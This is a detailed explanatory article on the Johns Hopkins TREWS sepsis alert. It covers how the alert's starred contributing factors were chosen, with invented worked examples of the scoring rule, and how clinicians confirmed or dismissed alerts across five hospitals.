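# How clinicians used the contributing-factor display in the Johns Hopkins TREWS sepsis alert

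## Sepsis, the TREWS alert and its deployment in five hospitals

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scans the electronic records of hospital patients and flags those who seem to have sepsis or to be developing it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, and the company Bayesian Health sells it. Five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C. area put it into general use between 2018 and 2019. When a clinician opened an alert, a page in the patient's record listed the measurements behind it, with a star beside the most important ones.

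The list of contributing factors was meant to explain the alert, but it is hard to establish whether it changed what anyone did. The developers and their colleagues published an interview study, an analysis of logged responses and a study of patient outcomes. None of these measured whether clinicians read the starred factors or compared alerts with and without the list. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from what the alert was for, what it replaced, when it fired, and what clinicians already knew by the time they saw it.

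### Sepsis and the three-hour window

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, blood pressure drops and stays low even after staff give fluids. *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock* (Katharine Henry, Hager, Pronovost and Saria, 2015) puts the number of cases of severe sepsis and septic shock in the United States at 750,000 a year and attributes 20 to 30% of hospital deaths to them.

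The early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many other illnesses, as CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* points out. Patients also differ greatly in how the disease appears and progresses, which *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (2026) treats as the central difficulty. *Unsupervised clustering for sepsis identification in large-scale patient data* (2025) notes that sepsis has no true reference standard, such as a definitive test, and that experts have changed the consensus definition several times. This affects every number about TREWS, because someone first had to decide which patients had sepsis.

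Doctors try to treat sepsis quickly because delay seems to increase the risk of death. Hager and colleagues cite a study of septic shock in which mortality rose by 7.6% for each hour that treatment was delayed after blood pressure fell. CIDRAP gives 8% an hour for sepsis in general, which looks like much the same figure applied to all sepsis patients instead of only the sickest. The link between earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths is more certain than the exact number. But a false alarm is also a problem if it leads to antibiotics that the patient did not need.

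American hospitals also have a regulatory reason to treat sepsis quickly. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programs, scores them on SEP-1, a set of timed steps for treating severe sepsis and septic shock. The Quality Reporting Center (2016), which trains hospitals in the measure, gives the example of a patient who shows severe sepsis at 3 p.m. By 6 p.m. the staff must have measured lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are under stress), drawn blood cultures, and then given antibiotics. If the first lactate result is above 2, they have until 9 p.m. to repeat the test.

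SEP-1 was still in use in May 2026, both for quality reporting and in a program that ties hospital payments to performance, according to the notice for the Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026). Whether it benefits patients is less certain. Becker's, a trade publication for hospital managers, describes a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which compliance was not associated with lower mortality after the researchers adjusted for patient complexity. Patients whose care missed the targets tended to be older and sicker to begin with, and more of them arrived without a fever.

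The TREWS studies take their three-hour window from SEP-1, but they count from when the alert appears, whereas SEP-1 counts from when the patient shows severe sepsis. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), a preprint analyzing logged responses, defines a response as timely if a provider (a physician or advanced practice provider) entered it within three hours of the alert.

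### The pop-up that came before

One of the five hospitals already had a sepsis alert, and its staff did not like it. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), who interviewed clinicians there for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, described the alert as rule-based, meaning that it fired when measurements crossed fixed thresholds. A pop-up appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) plus one of the SEP-1 criteria for organ dysfunction.

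Nguyen, Mwakalindile and colleagues (2014), in *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, tested a very similar rule at a hospital in Alabama. The four SIRS signs were fever, a fast heart rate, fast breathing and a high white blood cell count. For organ dysfunction, the rule required a systolic blood pressure of 90 or below, or a lactate of 2.0 or above. Such a rule can easily flag patients who don't have sepsis, because pain alone can cause a fast heart rate and fast breathing, and a single low blood pressure reading is then enough to meet the criteria.

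Clinicians told the interviewers that the pop-up was often wrong and that it came back for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after the provider had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The hospital had no usable records of the old alerts, so nobody knows how often they were wrong. Henry and colleagues instead cite evaluations of similar criteria elsewhere, in which fewer than 20% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The hospital turned the pop-up off once TREWS was running. Clinicians were therefore comparing TREWS with a rather poor alert, and some of their goodwill toward it may have come more from the pop-up's removal than from anything on the new page.

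### From TREWScore to TREWS

The research began with the narrower task of predicting septic shock. In 2015 Hager and colleagues used intensive care records to train TREWScore, a model that predicted which patients would develop it. Their algorithm selected the most informative of 54 candidate measurements and learned a weight for each. They tested the model on 3,011 other patients, 455 of whom went into shock. It identified 85% of these, a median of 28 hours before onset, and wrongly flagged 33% of the rest. A routine screen based on SIRS criteria identified 74%, with slightly more false alarms.

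The deployed TREWS model descends from the 2015 algorithm, but it covered emergency departments and ordinary wards as well as intensive care, and it was meant to detect sepsis in general, not only septic shock. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Warning! Sepsis Ahead* presents the 2015 algorithm as the one that now powers TREWS.

The developers trained TREWS on five years of records from three hospitals. Its inputs were laboratory results, vital signs, notes, past procedures, medical history and medications other than antibiotics. They presumably left antibiotics out because an antibiotic order usually means that someone already suspects an infection, so a model that relied on such orders would tend to send alerts after the doctor had made up their mind. The model combines its inputs into one risk score and applies the threshold to that score rather than to any single measurement. A heart rate of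 105 might add a lot to one patient's risk and almost nothing to another's, depending on the rest of the record.

Sepsis looks different in a healthy forty-year-old with pneumonia than in a frail patient with heart failure, and a single set of weights may fit neither of them well. The method therefore identifies several types of sepsis automatically from the data, as Henry and colleagues explain in the interview paper. The general approach, called a "mixture of experts", blends the outputs of several smaller predictors, each suited to one kind of case, according to which kind the patient most resembles. This makes the reasons behind an alert harder to present than they would be with a checklist.

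Another part of the model deals with conditions that mimic sepsis. A patient with chronic kidney disease, for instance, has abnormal kidney results even without sepsis, and a fixed rule would count them as organ dysfunction. TREWS takes such existing illnesses into account before it treats an abnormal value as a warning. The developers also list a technique for suppressing unreliable alerts. Methods of this kind generally estimate how reliable a prediction is for the particular patient and withhold the alert if reliability is too low, for example because key measurements are missing or the patient is unlike those in the training data.

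### Five hospitals, one at a time

Every hospital used the same model with the same parameters, but the developers set the alert threshold separately for each one. Before each launch, they ran the model on that hospital's past records and chose the threshold that would have caught 80% of its sepsis cases. A lower threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms, so this choice largely determined how often staff would see an alert.

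The launches were staggered. Henry and colleagues counted alerts at each hospital only after every unit there had the system. All five data sets end on March 31, 2020, as the first wave of Covid-19 was arriving.

| Hospital | Alerts counted from | Months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Howard County General Hospital | April 1, 2018 | 24 |
| Suburban Hospital | October 1, 2018 | 18 |
| Bayview Medical Center | February 1, 2019 | 14 |
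| Johns Hopkins Hospital | April 1, 2019 | 12 |
| Sibley Memorial Hospital | May 1, 2019 | 11 |

The interview paper does not name its hospital but describes it as a 285-bed non-teaching hospital where TREWS was deployed in the emergency department from November 2017 and in all inpatient units from March 2018. Of the five hospitals, only Howard County has matching deployment dates.

Each launch began with meetings in which educators, including clinicians from the site and members of the development team, explained the tool to staff and looked for "clinical champions", colleagues who would vouch for it locally. During this time the alert ran invisibly in the background so that the technical team could monitor how many alerts it produced and for whom. After a pilot with some of the users, the alert went live in the emergency department and all inpatient units. From the start of the process,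 the technical and clinical teams received weekly emails summarizing alert volume, performance and use.

At the interview hospital, the team also went to staff meetings, met individually with users who asked, and added a feedback button for questions about the system's behavior. Many clinicians had heard a person explain what kinds of information TREWS used before they opened a live alert, so if they seemed to understand or trust the system, the factor display is only one possible reason.

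### A silent icon and a late alert

The TREWS alert appeared as an icon beside the patient's name in the clinician's list, and providers could click it to open the alert page. The page prompted them to judge whether the patient had sepsis, but they could ignore the icon or leave the page without answering. The developers chose this design to spare clinicians interruptions and "alert fatigue", the habit of ignoring alarms after getting too many.

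The choice affects what can be learned from the logs. A provider could see from the icon alone that a patient might have sepsis, then walk to the bedside and order antibiotics without opening the page. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their records would miss such a case. Opening the page was voluntary, but a provider may have done so to record an answer and not to study the factors.

The timing of the alert matters even more, I would argue no—

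(The unfinished sentence above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.)

The version at the interview hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerted, a change the developers made after feedback from providers. Clinicians there wanted to check a warning against the patient's condition, which they couldn't do before symptoms appeared. Waiting for organ dysfunction reduced the lead time. Of the patients TREWScore caught in the 2015 tests, it identified about two-thirds before any sepsis-related organ dysfunction.

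It also means that by the time an alert appeared, the record already contained at least one abnormal finding that a doctor could interpret unaided. A provider who agreed with the alert may have based that judgment on the blood pressure or the lactate, whether or not it was starred.

### Measuring the alert

Henry and colleagues report 469,419 hospital visits, of which 9,805 counted as sepsis. TREWS flagged 31,591 visits, including 8,033 of the sepsis cases. It therefore caught 82% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and about 25% of the visits it flagged counted as sepsis (its precision). The preprint's discussion of precision uses a higher figure, the 38% of answered alerts that providers confirmed. But providers had seen the alert before judging the case, so their confirmation is not an independent check on it.

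Precision also depends on how common the condition is. In the 2015 test, about 15% of patients went into shock, and roughly 31% of TREWScore's flags were right. At the same error rates, only about 5% of flags would be right in a population where 2% have the condition. TREWS had higher precision than that because it wrongly flagged only about 5% of visits without sepsis.

The FDA (2026) cleared a later commercial version, Bayesian Health's sepsis device, in April 2026. The FDA file does not use the name TREWS, but HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) identifies the product as TREWS. The device flagged 79.4% of septic visits within 24 hours of onset, and 11.7% of its flags were correct. These figures are not comparable with those from 2018 to 2020, because here every flag counted separately and physicians reviewed the possible cases.

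The earlier studies used a retrospective sepsis label as their reference standard, which a computer assigns after the visit. The computer looks for orders that indicate a suspected infection and for organ dysfunction within 48 hours of each other, and discounts abnormalities that another illness explains. In *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping* (Henry, Hager and colleagues, 2019), physicians reviewed cases that the method had identified and confirmed 79% as sepsis. When compared with billing codes, the method produced far fewer apparent false positives than the SEP-1 or Sepsis-3 definitions at the same sensitivity.

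So the label is decent but not independent of the alert. Both are based partly on organ dysfunction and correct for confounding illnesses. An alert could even help create a label by prompting a doctor to order the tests or treatment that count as suspicion of infection.

Many of the TREWS results are "adjusted" comparisons, which use a statistical model to estimate the difference between patients who are alike in certain recorded respects. In the preprint, these included age, chronic illness, severity, symptoms, time of day, department and the provider's experience with TREWS. Adjustment matters because providers may answer alerts faster when a patient looks obviously septic. Such patients would probably get antibiotics sooner anyway, but in a plain comparison of fast and slow answers, the difference would look like an effect of the alert. Adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody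 recorded, such as how ill the patient looked.

Some of the people who produced this evidence have a financial stake in it. Suchi Saria, a senior author of the preprint and the interview paper, founded Bayesian Health and holds equity in it. Under a license agreement with the company, Saria, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to shares of revenue, and the university also owns equity. The university reviewed and approved the arrangement under its conflict-of-interest policies.

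## What the alert page showed and how its starred factors were chosen

A provider who clicked the TREWS icon opened a page in the patient's chart with three main sections: a nursing assessment, a provider evaluation and an area for managing treatment. The page showed the contributing factors, two probability estimates and the status of the patient's sepsis treatments, and providers could order more treatment from it.

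### One page for several jobs

According to Henry and colleagues, everyone who opened the page could see all three sections, but what they could do there depended on their role. A nurse could screen the alert first and escalate it to a provider if the patient had signs of a new or worsening infection, or had become confused. Only providers could place orders.

The page's nursing section added information from the bedside, where nurses often notice confusion before anyone records it in a form a model can use. If a provider took an alert more seriously after reading the page, the reason could therefore have been a nurse's assessment rather than the model's list of factors.

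In the evaluation section, the provider could confirm the alert, dismiss it or pause it until more information came in. The treatment section showed which steps of sepsis care were done and which were outstanding. Becker's Hospital Review's *Johns Hopkins implements EHR alerts for sepsis detection*, written during the rollout, mentions antibiotics and blood cultures, both SEP-1 steps, as measures that the system suggested. A provider might well open the page just to check whether someone had drawn the cultures, not to learn why the alert had fired.

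The two probabilities were for sepsis and for death, although the developers' descriptions differ on whether the first was for sepsis or for "severe sepsis". One could be high while the other was low, since a frail patient with advanced cancer may be likely to die even without an infection, and a young patient with early sepsis may be likely to survive. The developers based the stars on the model's predicted risk, which for TREWS means the risk of sepsis, so a provider could not assume that a starred value explained the probability of death.

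The factor list gave the name and value of each measurement, nearly all of which were already in the chart. The stars singled out some of these measurements, and how useful that was must have depended on the length of the list. Henry and colleagues don't say how many inputs the deployed model had, but the 2015 algorithm had 54 candidate measurements and the version cleared in 2026 has 115 inputs. In a list of that size, the stars would provide most of the explanation.

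Each factor on the page either had a star or didn't. The page showed no numeric ranking, so clinicians could not see which starred factor ranked highest or by how much.

### The rule behind the stars

The developers scored each input by changing it and checking how much the predicted risk moved. They replaced the patient's own value with the population mean, left everything else in the record as it was, and ran the model again:

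importance of a value = | risk with the patient's own value − risk with the population mean in its place |

The vertical bars mean absolute value, so a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 10 points give the same score. The software scored the other inputs the same way, ranked all the inputs by score and starred the top ones.

This method is sensible for a model like TREWS, which combines several smaller predictors and so has no single table of weights to display. It works on any model that calculates a risk from inputs. It also selects factors separately for each patient, so the same heart rate can be starred in one chart and not in another.

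An invented model with three inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. It is far simpler than TREWS, and none of its numbers come from the real system:

log-odds = −4 + 0.6 × lactate + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80) + 1.0 × altered mental state

Altered mental state is 1 if the patient is confused or drowsy and 0 if not. Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate contributions be added together. The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of zero correspond to a 50% risk.

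Suppose a confused patient has a lactate of 3.5 and a heart rate of 110. Lactate contributes 2.1, heart rate 0.9 and mental state 1.0. These add up to 4, which cancels the −4 at the start of the formula, so the patient's risk is 50%.

If the population mean for lactate is 1.5, replacing 3.5 with that mean reduces lactate's contribution from 2.1 to 0.9. The log-odds fall to −1.2 and the risk falls from 50% to 23%, so the importance of lactate is 27 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for all three inputs.

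| Input | Patient's value | Population mean | Risk after replacement | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 3.5 | 1.5 | 23% | 27 points |
| Altered mental state | 1 | 0.1 | 29% | 21 points |
| Heart rate | 110 | 85 | 32% | 18 points |

Lactate ranks first. If the page had room for two stars, lactate and mental state would get them, and heart rate would appear without a star even though it scored only 3 points less than mental state.

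The scores are also not shares of the risk. They add up to 66 points, more than the patient's entire risk of 50%. Replacing all three values at once lowers the risk to about 5%, a drop of only 45 points. The drop is smaller than the sum because the curve that converts log-odds into risk flattens out toward zero, so each further replacement has less effect. If the page had shown "27, 21, 18", clinicians could easily have taken the numbers for a breakdown of the risk. Henry and colleagues don't explain why they left the numbers out, and clinicians at the interview hospital had little time even for the stars.

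Leaving them out, though, meant that the stars showed a factor's rank but not the size of its effect. If the same patient had other bad findings that added another 4 to the log-odds, the risk would be 98%, and replacing any one of the three values would lower it by less than 4 percentage points. Lactate would still rank first among these three, and its star would look the same as it did when lactate accounted for a 27-point difference.

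### Where a star could mislead

Several problems follow from the rule itself. Henry and colleagues do not report how often any of them occurred on the real alert page, so the cases below, which use invented numbers, show only what could happen.

When two abnormal values carry the same information, both can fail to get a star. Creatinine and urea are both waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model adds 2 to the log-odds if *either* of them is high, and a patient with a risk of 50% has high levels of both. Replacing creatinine with its mean changes nothing, because the urea is still high, so creatinine scores zero. Urea scores zero for the same reason. Neither gets a star, even though replacing both would lower the risk from 50% to 12%.

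A milder version can occur even in a model that just adds things up. If the invented formula had two lactate readings with the same value and split the weight of 0.6 evenly between them, each reading would score 15 points. Lactate would drop from first place to below heart rate, although the patient and the risk would be the same. I expect sepsis data to contain many such overlaps, since failing circulation can raise lactate, lower blood pressure and cause confusion together.

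Because values are compared with the population mean, a value at the mean always scores zero, however large its weight in the model. This is usually reasonable, but a normal result can be informative, as when a patient with pneumonia has an average temperature only because of a fever-reducing drug.

The ranking also depends on which patients are included in the mean, which Henry and colleagues don't specify. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are already worried, so the mean is probably higher among tested patients than among all patients. With a mean of 2.5 instead of 1.5, lactate in the worked example would score 15 points instead of 27 and fall from first place to last.

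Some replacements also produce impossible or unlikely patients. A patient cannot have an altered mental state of 0.1, and one with an average systolic blood pressure would not normally have the very low mean pressure still in the record. The model's estimates for these patients may be unreliable because it was trained on few or no similar ones.

The absolute value causes a different problem because it discards the direction of the change. If the patient in the table had a heart rate of 60 instead of 110, the risk would be 18%. Replacing that heart rate with the mean of 85 would raise the risk to 32%, so heart rate would score 14, ahead of lactate at 12 and mental state at 10. It would be the first to get a star, even though it is the only reassuring finding of the three.

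A clinician would probably not be misled by a starred heart rate of 60. Medical history is harder to interpret, and the design of TREWS could have made it more so. The model discounts abnormal kidney results in patients with chronic kidney disease. If the software replaced that diagnosis with the population mean, the same results would look more alarming and the risk would rise. "Chronic kidney disease" could then be starred because it lowered the risk, and a provider could reasonably read it as a reason for the alert.

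The rule also doesn't identify what triggered the alert. It compares the patient with an average patient, but a clinician often wants to know what has changed in the past hour. Suppose the patient in the table was confused all morning, with a lactate of 3.5, a heart rate of 85 and a risk of 32%. At noon the heart rate rises to 110, which raises the risk to 50%, past an alert threshold of, say, 40%. The rise in heart rate triggered the alert, but heart rate has the lowest score of the three factors.

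At the interview hospital, TREWS alerted only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, but the stars depended only on the predicted risk. A falling blood pressure could therefore have triggered the alert without getting a star, if the risk was already high for other reasons.

A factor that strongly affects the model's risk estimate may not be important to the illness itself. In the invented formula, a drug that slowed the heart from 110 to 85 would cut the estimated risk from 50% to 32% without treating the infection. Similarly, doctors measure lactate to follow the patient's condition, but they treat whatever is raising it. The antibiotics and blood cultures that Becker's Hospital Review mentions are part of sepsis care in general. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the page matched treatments to particular stars.

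### What the published description leaves open

Henry and colleagues describe the scoring rule clearly enough for someone else to program it, but not the finished display. They do not state in the main text how many factors were starred or whether every alert had the same number of stars. With a fixed number, some values would be starred even when none mattered much. Requiring a minimum score would avoid that, but might leave some alerts with no stars. The number also affects how useful the stars could be, since two in a list of fifty would narrow a reader's attention considerably, while fifteen would leave the reader to do most of the sorting.

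The text also doesn't cover direction, meaning whether an input raised or lowered the risk. The developers ranked inputs by the size of the change, but they could have removed the risk-lowering ones before assigning stars, or marked them with an arrow or a color. Either step would have prevented the heart-rate and kidney-disease errors described above. Without one, clinicians had to work out the direction from their own knowledge of what each value normally means.

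Missing tests are another gap. TREWS had a method for handling missing data, so it could estimate a patient's risk without a lactate result. But a test that nobody ordered has no value to list or to replace with a mean, and its absence may still affect the estimate. Henry and colleagues also mention that the model learned from providers' behavior over time to improve its later predictions for a patient, but they don't explain whether the factors included anything of this kind. If they didn't, the page could have omitted part of the reason for a repeated alert.

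It is also unclear whether the list was fixed at the time of the alert or updated as new results arrived. Current values are more useful for treating the patient, but a provider who opened the page two hours later would need the original ones to understand the alert.

These gaps limit what we can conclude from the interviews and logs about explanations in general. Clinicians might use a display with three stars and arrows for direction but ignore one with a dozen unexplained stars.

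### The factor display in the version the FDA cleared

The documents that the FDA (2026) published with its clearance describe a simpler display. In a summary included with them, Bayesian Health describes the device's output as a flag in the patient's record reading "Sepsis Risk High". A linked application gives details of each flag, including a summary of clinical factors "potentially contributing" to it. The documents do not mention stars or a rule for choosing the factors, so it is unclear how much of the 2018 page was kept.

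The model behind the flag uses 115 inputs, including medical history, the complaint that brought the patient to the emergency department, laboratory results, vital signs, procedures, medications and orders for specialist consultations. The earlier device that Bayesian Health used as its reference for clearance, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, takes up to 22 inputs and gives a risk score and one of four risk categories. The only output listed for the Bayesian Health device is the flag. The description does not include the sepsis and mortality probabilities from the older TREWS page, but the product may still show them, since a summary need not cover every item on the screen.

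The word "summary" could mean that the newer application shows only some of the 115 inputs, which would be an important change. The older page listed factors even if they had no star, so a skeptical provider could still find them. In the newer application, a factor that wasn't selected would not appear in the explanation. If the company still uses the same rule, two overlapping kidney results that cancelled each other's scores would both be missing.

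The word "potentially" in "potentially contributing" is also curious, because a company can calculate exactly how its own model's output changes when an input changes. If the summary came straight from such a calculation, the word should be unnecessary. The company may have chosen the factors partly for their clinical meaning, or the wording may be ordinary regulatory caution. Either way, the phrase refers to why the patient was flagged, not what is causing the illness, and that is the right way to read the older stars too.

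Some of the 115 inputs record what clinicians have already done. For example, a doctor's order for an infectious disease consult may raise the estimated risk because it reflects the doctor's suspicion. If the page then shows that order as a contributing factor, the next provider could mistake it for independent evidence of sepsis. The original TREWS model did not use antibiotic orders, but the FDA documents list medications among the new inputs without specifying whether these include antibiotics.

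Bayesian Health simulated variation in the device's input measurements and removed some of them to see how the scores and overall performance changed. This resembles the calculation behind the stars, but the test was meant to check that the device remained accurate. The results don't show whether the listed factors stayed the same when a measurement shifted slightly.

The company also tested whether users could understand and operate the device during critical tasks, and reported that it was safe and effective for them. The public summary does not list the tasks or the number of participants. Reading the factor summary may have been one of the tasks, but there is no separate result for it.

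## How clinicians confirmed or dismissed an alert, and how often

Providers at the five Johns Hopkins hospitals eventually answered 89% of TREWS alerts and dismissed most of those. The published logs don't show which factors anyone looked at, so these answers are the best record of what happened on the alert page. They record what providers concluded about their patients and how soon.

### From the icon to an answer

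In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease is on a general ward after a fall. Her blood pressure drops, and the TREWS icon appears beside her name. A nurse may screen the alert before the provider opens the page, but this step is optional.

The provider can then confirm the alert, dismiss it or pause it. To confirm it, the provider enters a suspected source of infection, such as the lungs or the urinary tract. Dismissing it takes longer, because the provider has to state that there is no new or worsening infection, then review a list of the patient's signs of organ dysfunction and remove those that are not due to sepsis. For this patient, the provider might attribute the high creatinine to her kidney disease and the low blood pressure to a heart drug she started that morning, and remove both. A provider who is still waiting for a chest X-ray can pause the alert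 and decide later.

These questions are about infection and organ damage, the two parts of the definition of sepsis, not the model. A provider can name a source of infection after seeing a wound or hearing a cough, without looking at the contributing factors.

The organ-dysfunction list was separate from the contributing factors, although a high creatinine could appear in both. A provider who dismissed an alert had to go through the organ-dysfunction list and decide what explained each sign, whereas the starred contributing factors were only there to read. The task probably made some providers think about individual measurements, but that doesn't show that they looked at the stars.

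TREWS was supposed to allow for existing illnesses, so if providers kept removing creatinine in patients with kidney disease, the adjustment was probably too weak. But Henry and colleagues do not report in their preprint how often providers removed signs or which ones they removed.

### How many alerts got an answer

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS flagged 31,591 of the 469,419 hospital visits it screened, or 6.7%. That is about 13 flagged visits per hospital per day, based on the number of months each hospital contributed. The preprint counts each flagged visit as one alert, so it does not show how often the icon reappeared for the same patient.

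| Time since the alert | Alerts answered | Share of all alerts | Share of answers that were confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 16,768 | 53% | 37% |
| Within 3 hours | 22,982 | 73% | 37% |
| Within 6 hours | 25,020 | 79% | 37% |
| Ever | 28,243 | 89% | 38% |

The developers usually cite the 89% as adoption, but it includes answers given at any time. More than a quarter of alerts had no answer within the three hours that counted as timely. Clinicians took more than six hours to answer 3,223 alerts. By then the team had probably made its main treatment decisions, and the answer may have been little more than paperwork.

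Even so, this response rate is high. Henry and colleagues compare it with earlier decision-support tools, whose users responded to 6% to 45% of alerts. Those tools covered many different clinical tasks, and studies can count responses differently, but even the 53% response rate that TREWS reached within an hour is above that range.

In all, 1,965 providers entered at least one evaluation, an average of about 14 each. Some must have entered far more, since most first alerts occurred in the emergency department. Many of the others used the alert page only occasionally, so they had few chances to learn how the stars varied between patients.

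The same analysis appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. In the interview paper, Henry and colleagues cite the journal version for the numbers of visits and alerts, the one- and three-hour response rates, and the 38% confirmation rate, all of which match the preprint.

Providers neither confirmed nor dismissed the remaining 3,348 alerts. Some may have missed the icon, and others may have treated the patient without opening the page. The preprint counts only confirmations and dismissals as evaluations, so this group would also include paused alerts that nobody returned to and alerts that a nurse screened and decided not to escalate.

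### How well the answers separated sepsis from false alarms

Providers answered 7,603 alerts on patients who had the retrospective sepsis label, and they confirmed 5,388 of these, or 71%. That figure means little without the matching one for patients who did not have the label, which the preprint does not give. The numbers in the middle column of this table were calculated by subtracting the figures for labeled patients from the published totals, so they and the rates based on them are not published results.

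| Provider's answer | With the sepsis label | Without the label | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| No answer | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

Providers confirmed 5,256 of the 20,640 alerts they answered on patients without the label, or about 25%. They were nearly three times as likely to confirm an alert when the patient had the label, so they were not simply accepting whatever TREWS flagged or clicking at random to clear the icon.

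Patients with the label accounted for about 27% of all answered alerts, 51% of confirmed alerts and 13% of dismissed alerts. Confirmed alerts were much more likely than dismissed ones to be for patients with the label, but nearly half were for patients without it.

Overall, the answers agreed with the label 74% of the time. Most alerts were false alarms by that label, so a provider who dismissed every alert unread would have agreed with it 73% of the time while missing every case of sepsis. The separate rates of 71% and 25% are therefore much more useful than the combined one.

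About 13% of the unanswered alerts were for patients with the label, nearly the same share as among dismissed alerts. Perhaps some providers glanced at the patient, saw no sign of sepsis and didn't record it. Providers eventually answered 95% of the alerts on patients with the label and 88% of the others. Henry and colleagues write that providers evaluated sepsis alerts at similar rates to alerts in general, which is true of the first three hours but not of the final totals.

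Subtracting one row of the published table from the next also shows how the answers changed with time, assuming that each alert counts once, when the provider answered it. In the first hour, providers confirmed 73% of the alerts they answered on patients with the label and 24% of those on other patients. For answers given after more than six hours, the figures were 63% and 28%. The difference between the two groups shrank even though providers who waited had more test results to go on. Difficult cases may have taken longer to answer. Patients who had already received several hours of treatment may also no longer have seemed to have sepsis "now", which was the question on the page.

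### Problems with the yardstick

All these rates depend on the retrospective label. An alert could help create that label by prompting a doctor to order tests or treatment for a suspected infection, and a provider who had just confirmed an alert would be especially likely to order them.

As an extreme example, suppose 100 patients have low blood pressure and a doctor tosses a coin to decide which alerts to confirm. The doctor orders cultures and antibiotics for the 50 confirmed patients and nothing for the other 50. A program that assigns the sepsis label based on those orders would label exactly the 50 confirmed patients. The doctor's answers would match the label perfectly, even though they involved no judgment.

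The real figures are far less extreme. Nearly half of the confirmed patients never got the label, so confirming an alert didn't guarantee it. But some of the 5,388 matches may exist only because confirming the alert led to the orders, and some of the 15,384 apparently correct dismissals may exist because dismissing the alert meant nobody ordered anything. Both effects would make providers look better at recognizing sepsis than they were.

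The problem predates TREWS, whose label adapts Adult Sepsis Event, a definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed for tracking sepsis through electronic records. According to *Performance of Risk Models for Antimicrobial Resistance in Adult Patients With Sepsis*, that definition infers an infection from blood cultures and at least four days of antibiotics. It also counts the use of a ventilator or of drugs that raise blood pressure as organ dysfunction. Treatment decisions therefore affect both halves of the definition. According to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, the CDC definition has a sensitivity and a precision of 70% each, and it favors patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment.

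The TREWS label seems to be better than the label it was derived from, but the physicians who reviewed its cases did not confirm 21% of them as sepsis. If the same share applied to the 7,603 answered alerts on patients with the label, about 1,600 of those patients did not have sepsis. The published 71% confirmation rate would then mean that providers confirmed somewhere between 63% of the real cases, if they also confirmed all 1,600 of the others, and 90%, if they dismissed all 1,600.

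Most of these doubtful cases were probably not healthy people wrongly flagged as septic. In the same review, Henry and colleagues found that 99% of the identified cases had a physician's confirmation, a billing code for sepsis or at least four days of antibiotics. Many of the disagreements were presumably about whether a patient with a real infection was ill enough to count as having sepsis. Reasonable doctors can differ on this, both at the bedside and when reviewing the record later.

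Timing causes errors in the other direction, because a provider judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, while the label applies to the whole visit. Suppose a surgical patient triggers an alert on Monday because of dehydration, and the provider correctly dismisses it. On Thursday the patient develops pneumonia and then sepsis. The visit gets the sepsis label, so Monday's dismissal appears in the table as a mistake.

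The validation study in the FDA file addressed this by counting a flag as correct only if it came within the 24 hours surrounding the onset of sepsis. A flag outside that window counted as a false positive even if the patient had sepsis at another point in the stay. The TREWS preprint describes no such window for its main counts. The mismatch was probably smaller where TREWS alerted only after organ dysfunction, as it did at the interview hospital, but it could still occur.

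A different definition of sepsis would also have changed the results. *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria* (2021) applied several common definitions to the same population and found low agreement about which patients had sepsis. The groups identified by each definition also differed in how ill they were, with hospital mortality ranging from 13.6 to 24.1%.

Henry and colleagues also analyzed a stricter group for a different purpose. These patients had the sepsis label and no antibiotic order before the alert. They received antibiotics within 24 hours after it and continued them for at least four days, or until they died in hospital, entered hospice or moved to another acute care facility. Providers answered 2,463 of these patients' alerts within three hours and confirmed 1,751, again 71%. The larger group's looser label, which included patients who received a day or two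 of precautionary antibiotics, therefore doesn't fully explain the dismissals in that group. However, membership in the stricter group also depended partly on providers' answers, because a provider who confirmed sepsis was more likely to start antibiotics and keep the patient on them.

For the other 712 patients in this group, a provider had dismissed the alert, which involved stating that there was no new or worsening infection. These patients were still on antibiotics within a day and stayed on them, so the dismissal was not a lasting decision to withhold treatment. In some cases the infection probably became clear only after the provider had answered. In others the provider may have suspected an infection all along and dismissed the alert because the patient did not seem to have *sepsis*, without paying much attention to the exact wording.

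### Why 89% adoption is not 89% agreement

Providers confirmed 34% of all TREWS alerts, dismissed 56% by indicating that the patient did not have sepsis, and left 11% unanswered. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* cites a physician who notes that clinicians were much more likely to address these alerts than those in previous studies, and explains that they "came to trust the alerts". Trust may well have contributed to the high response rate, since few people keep answering an alert they consider worthless, but most of the responses were dismissals.

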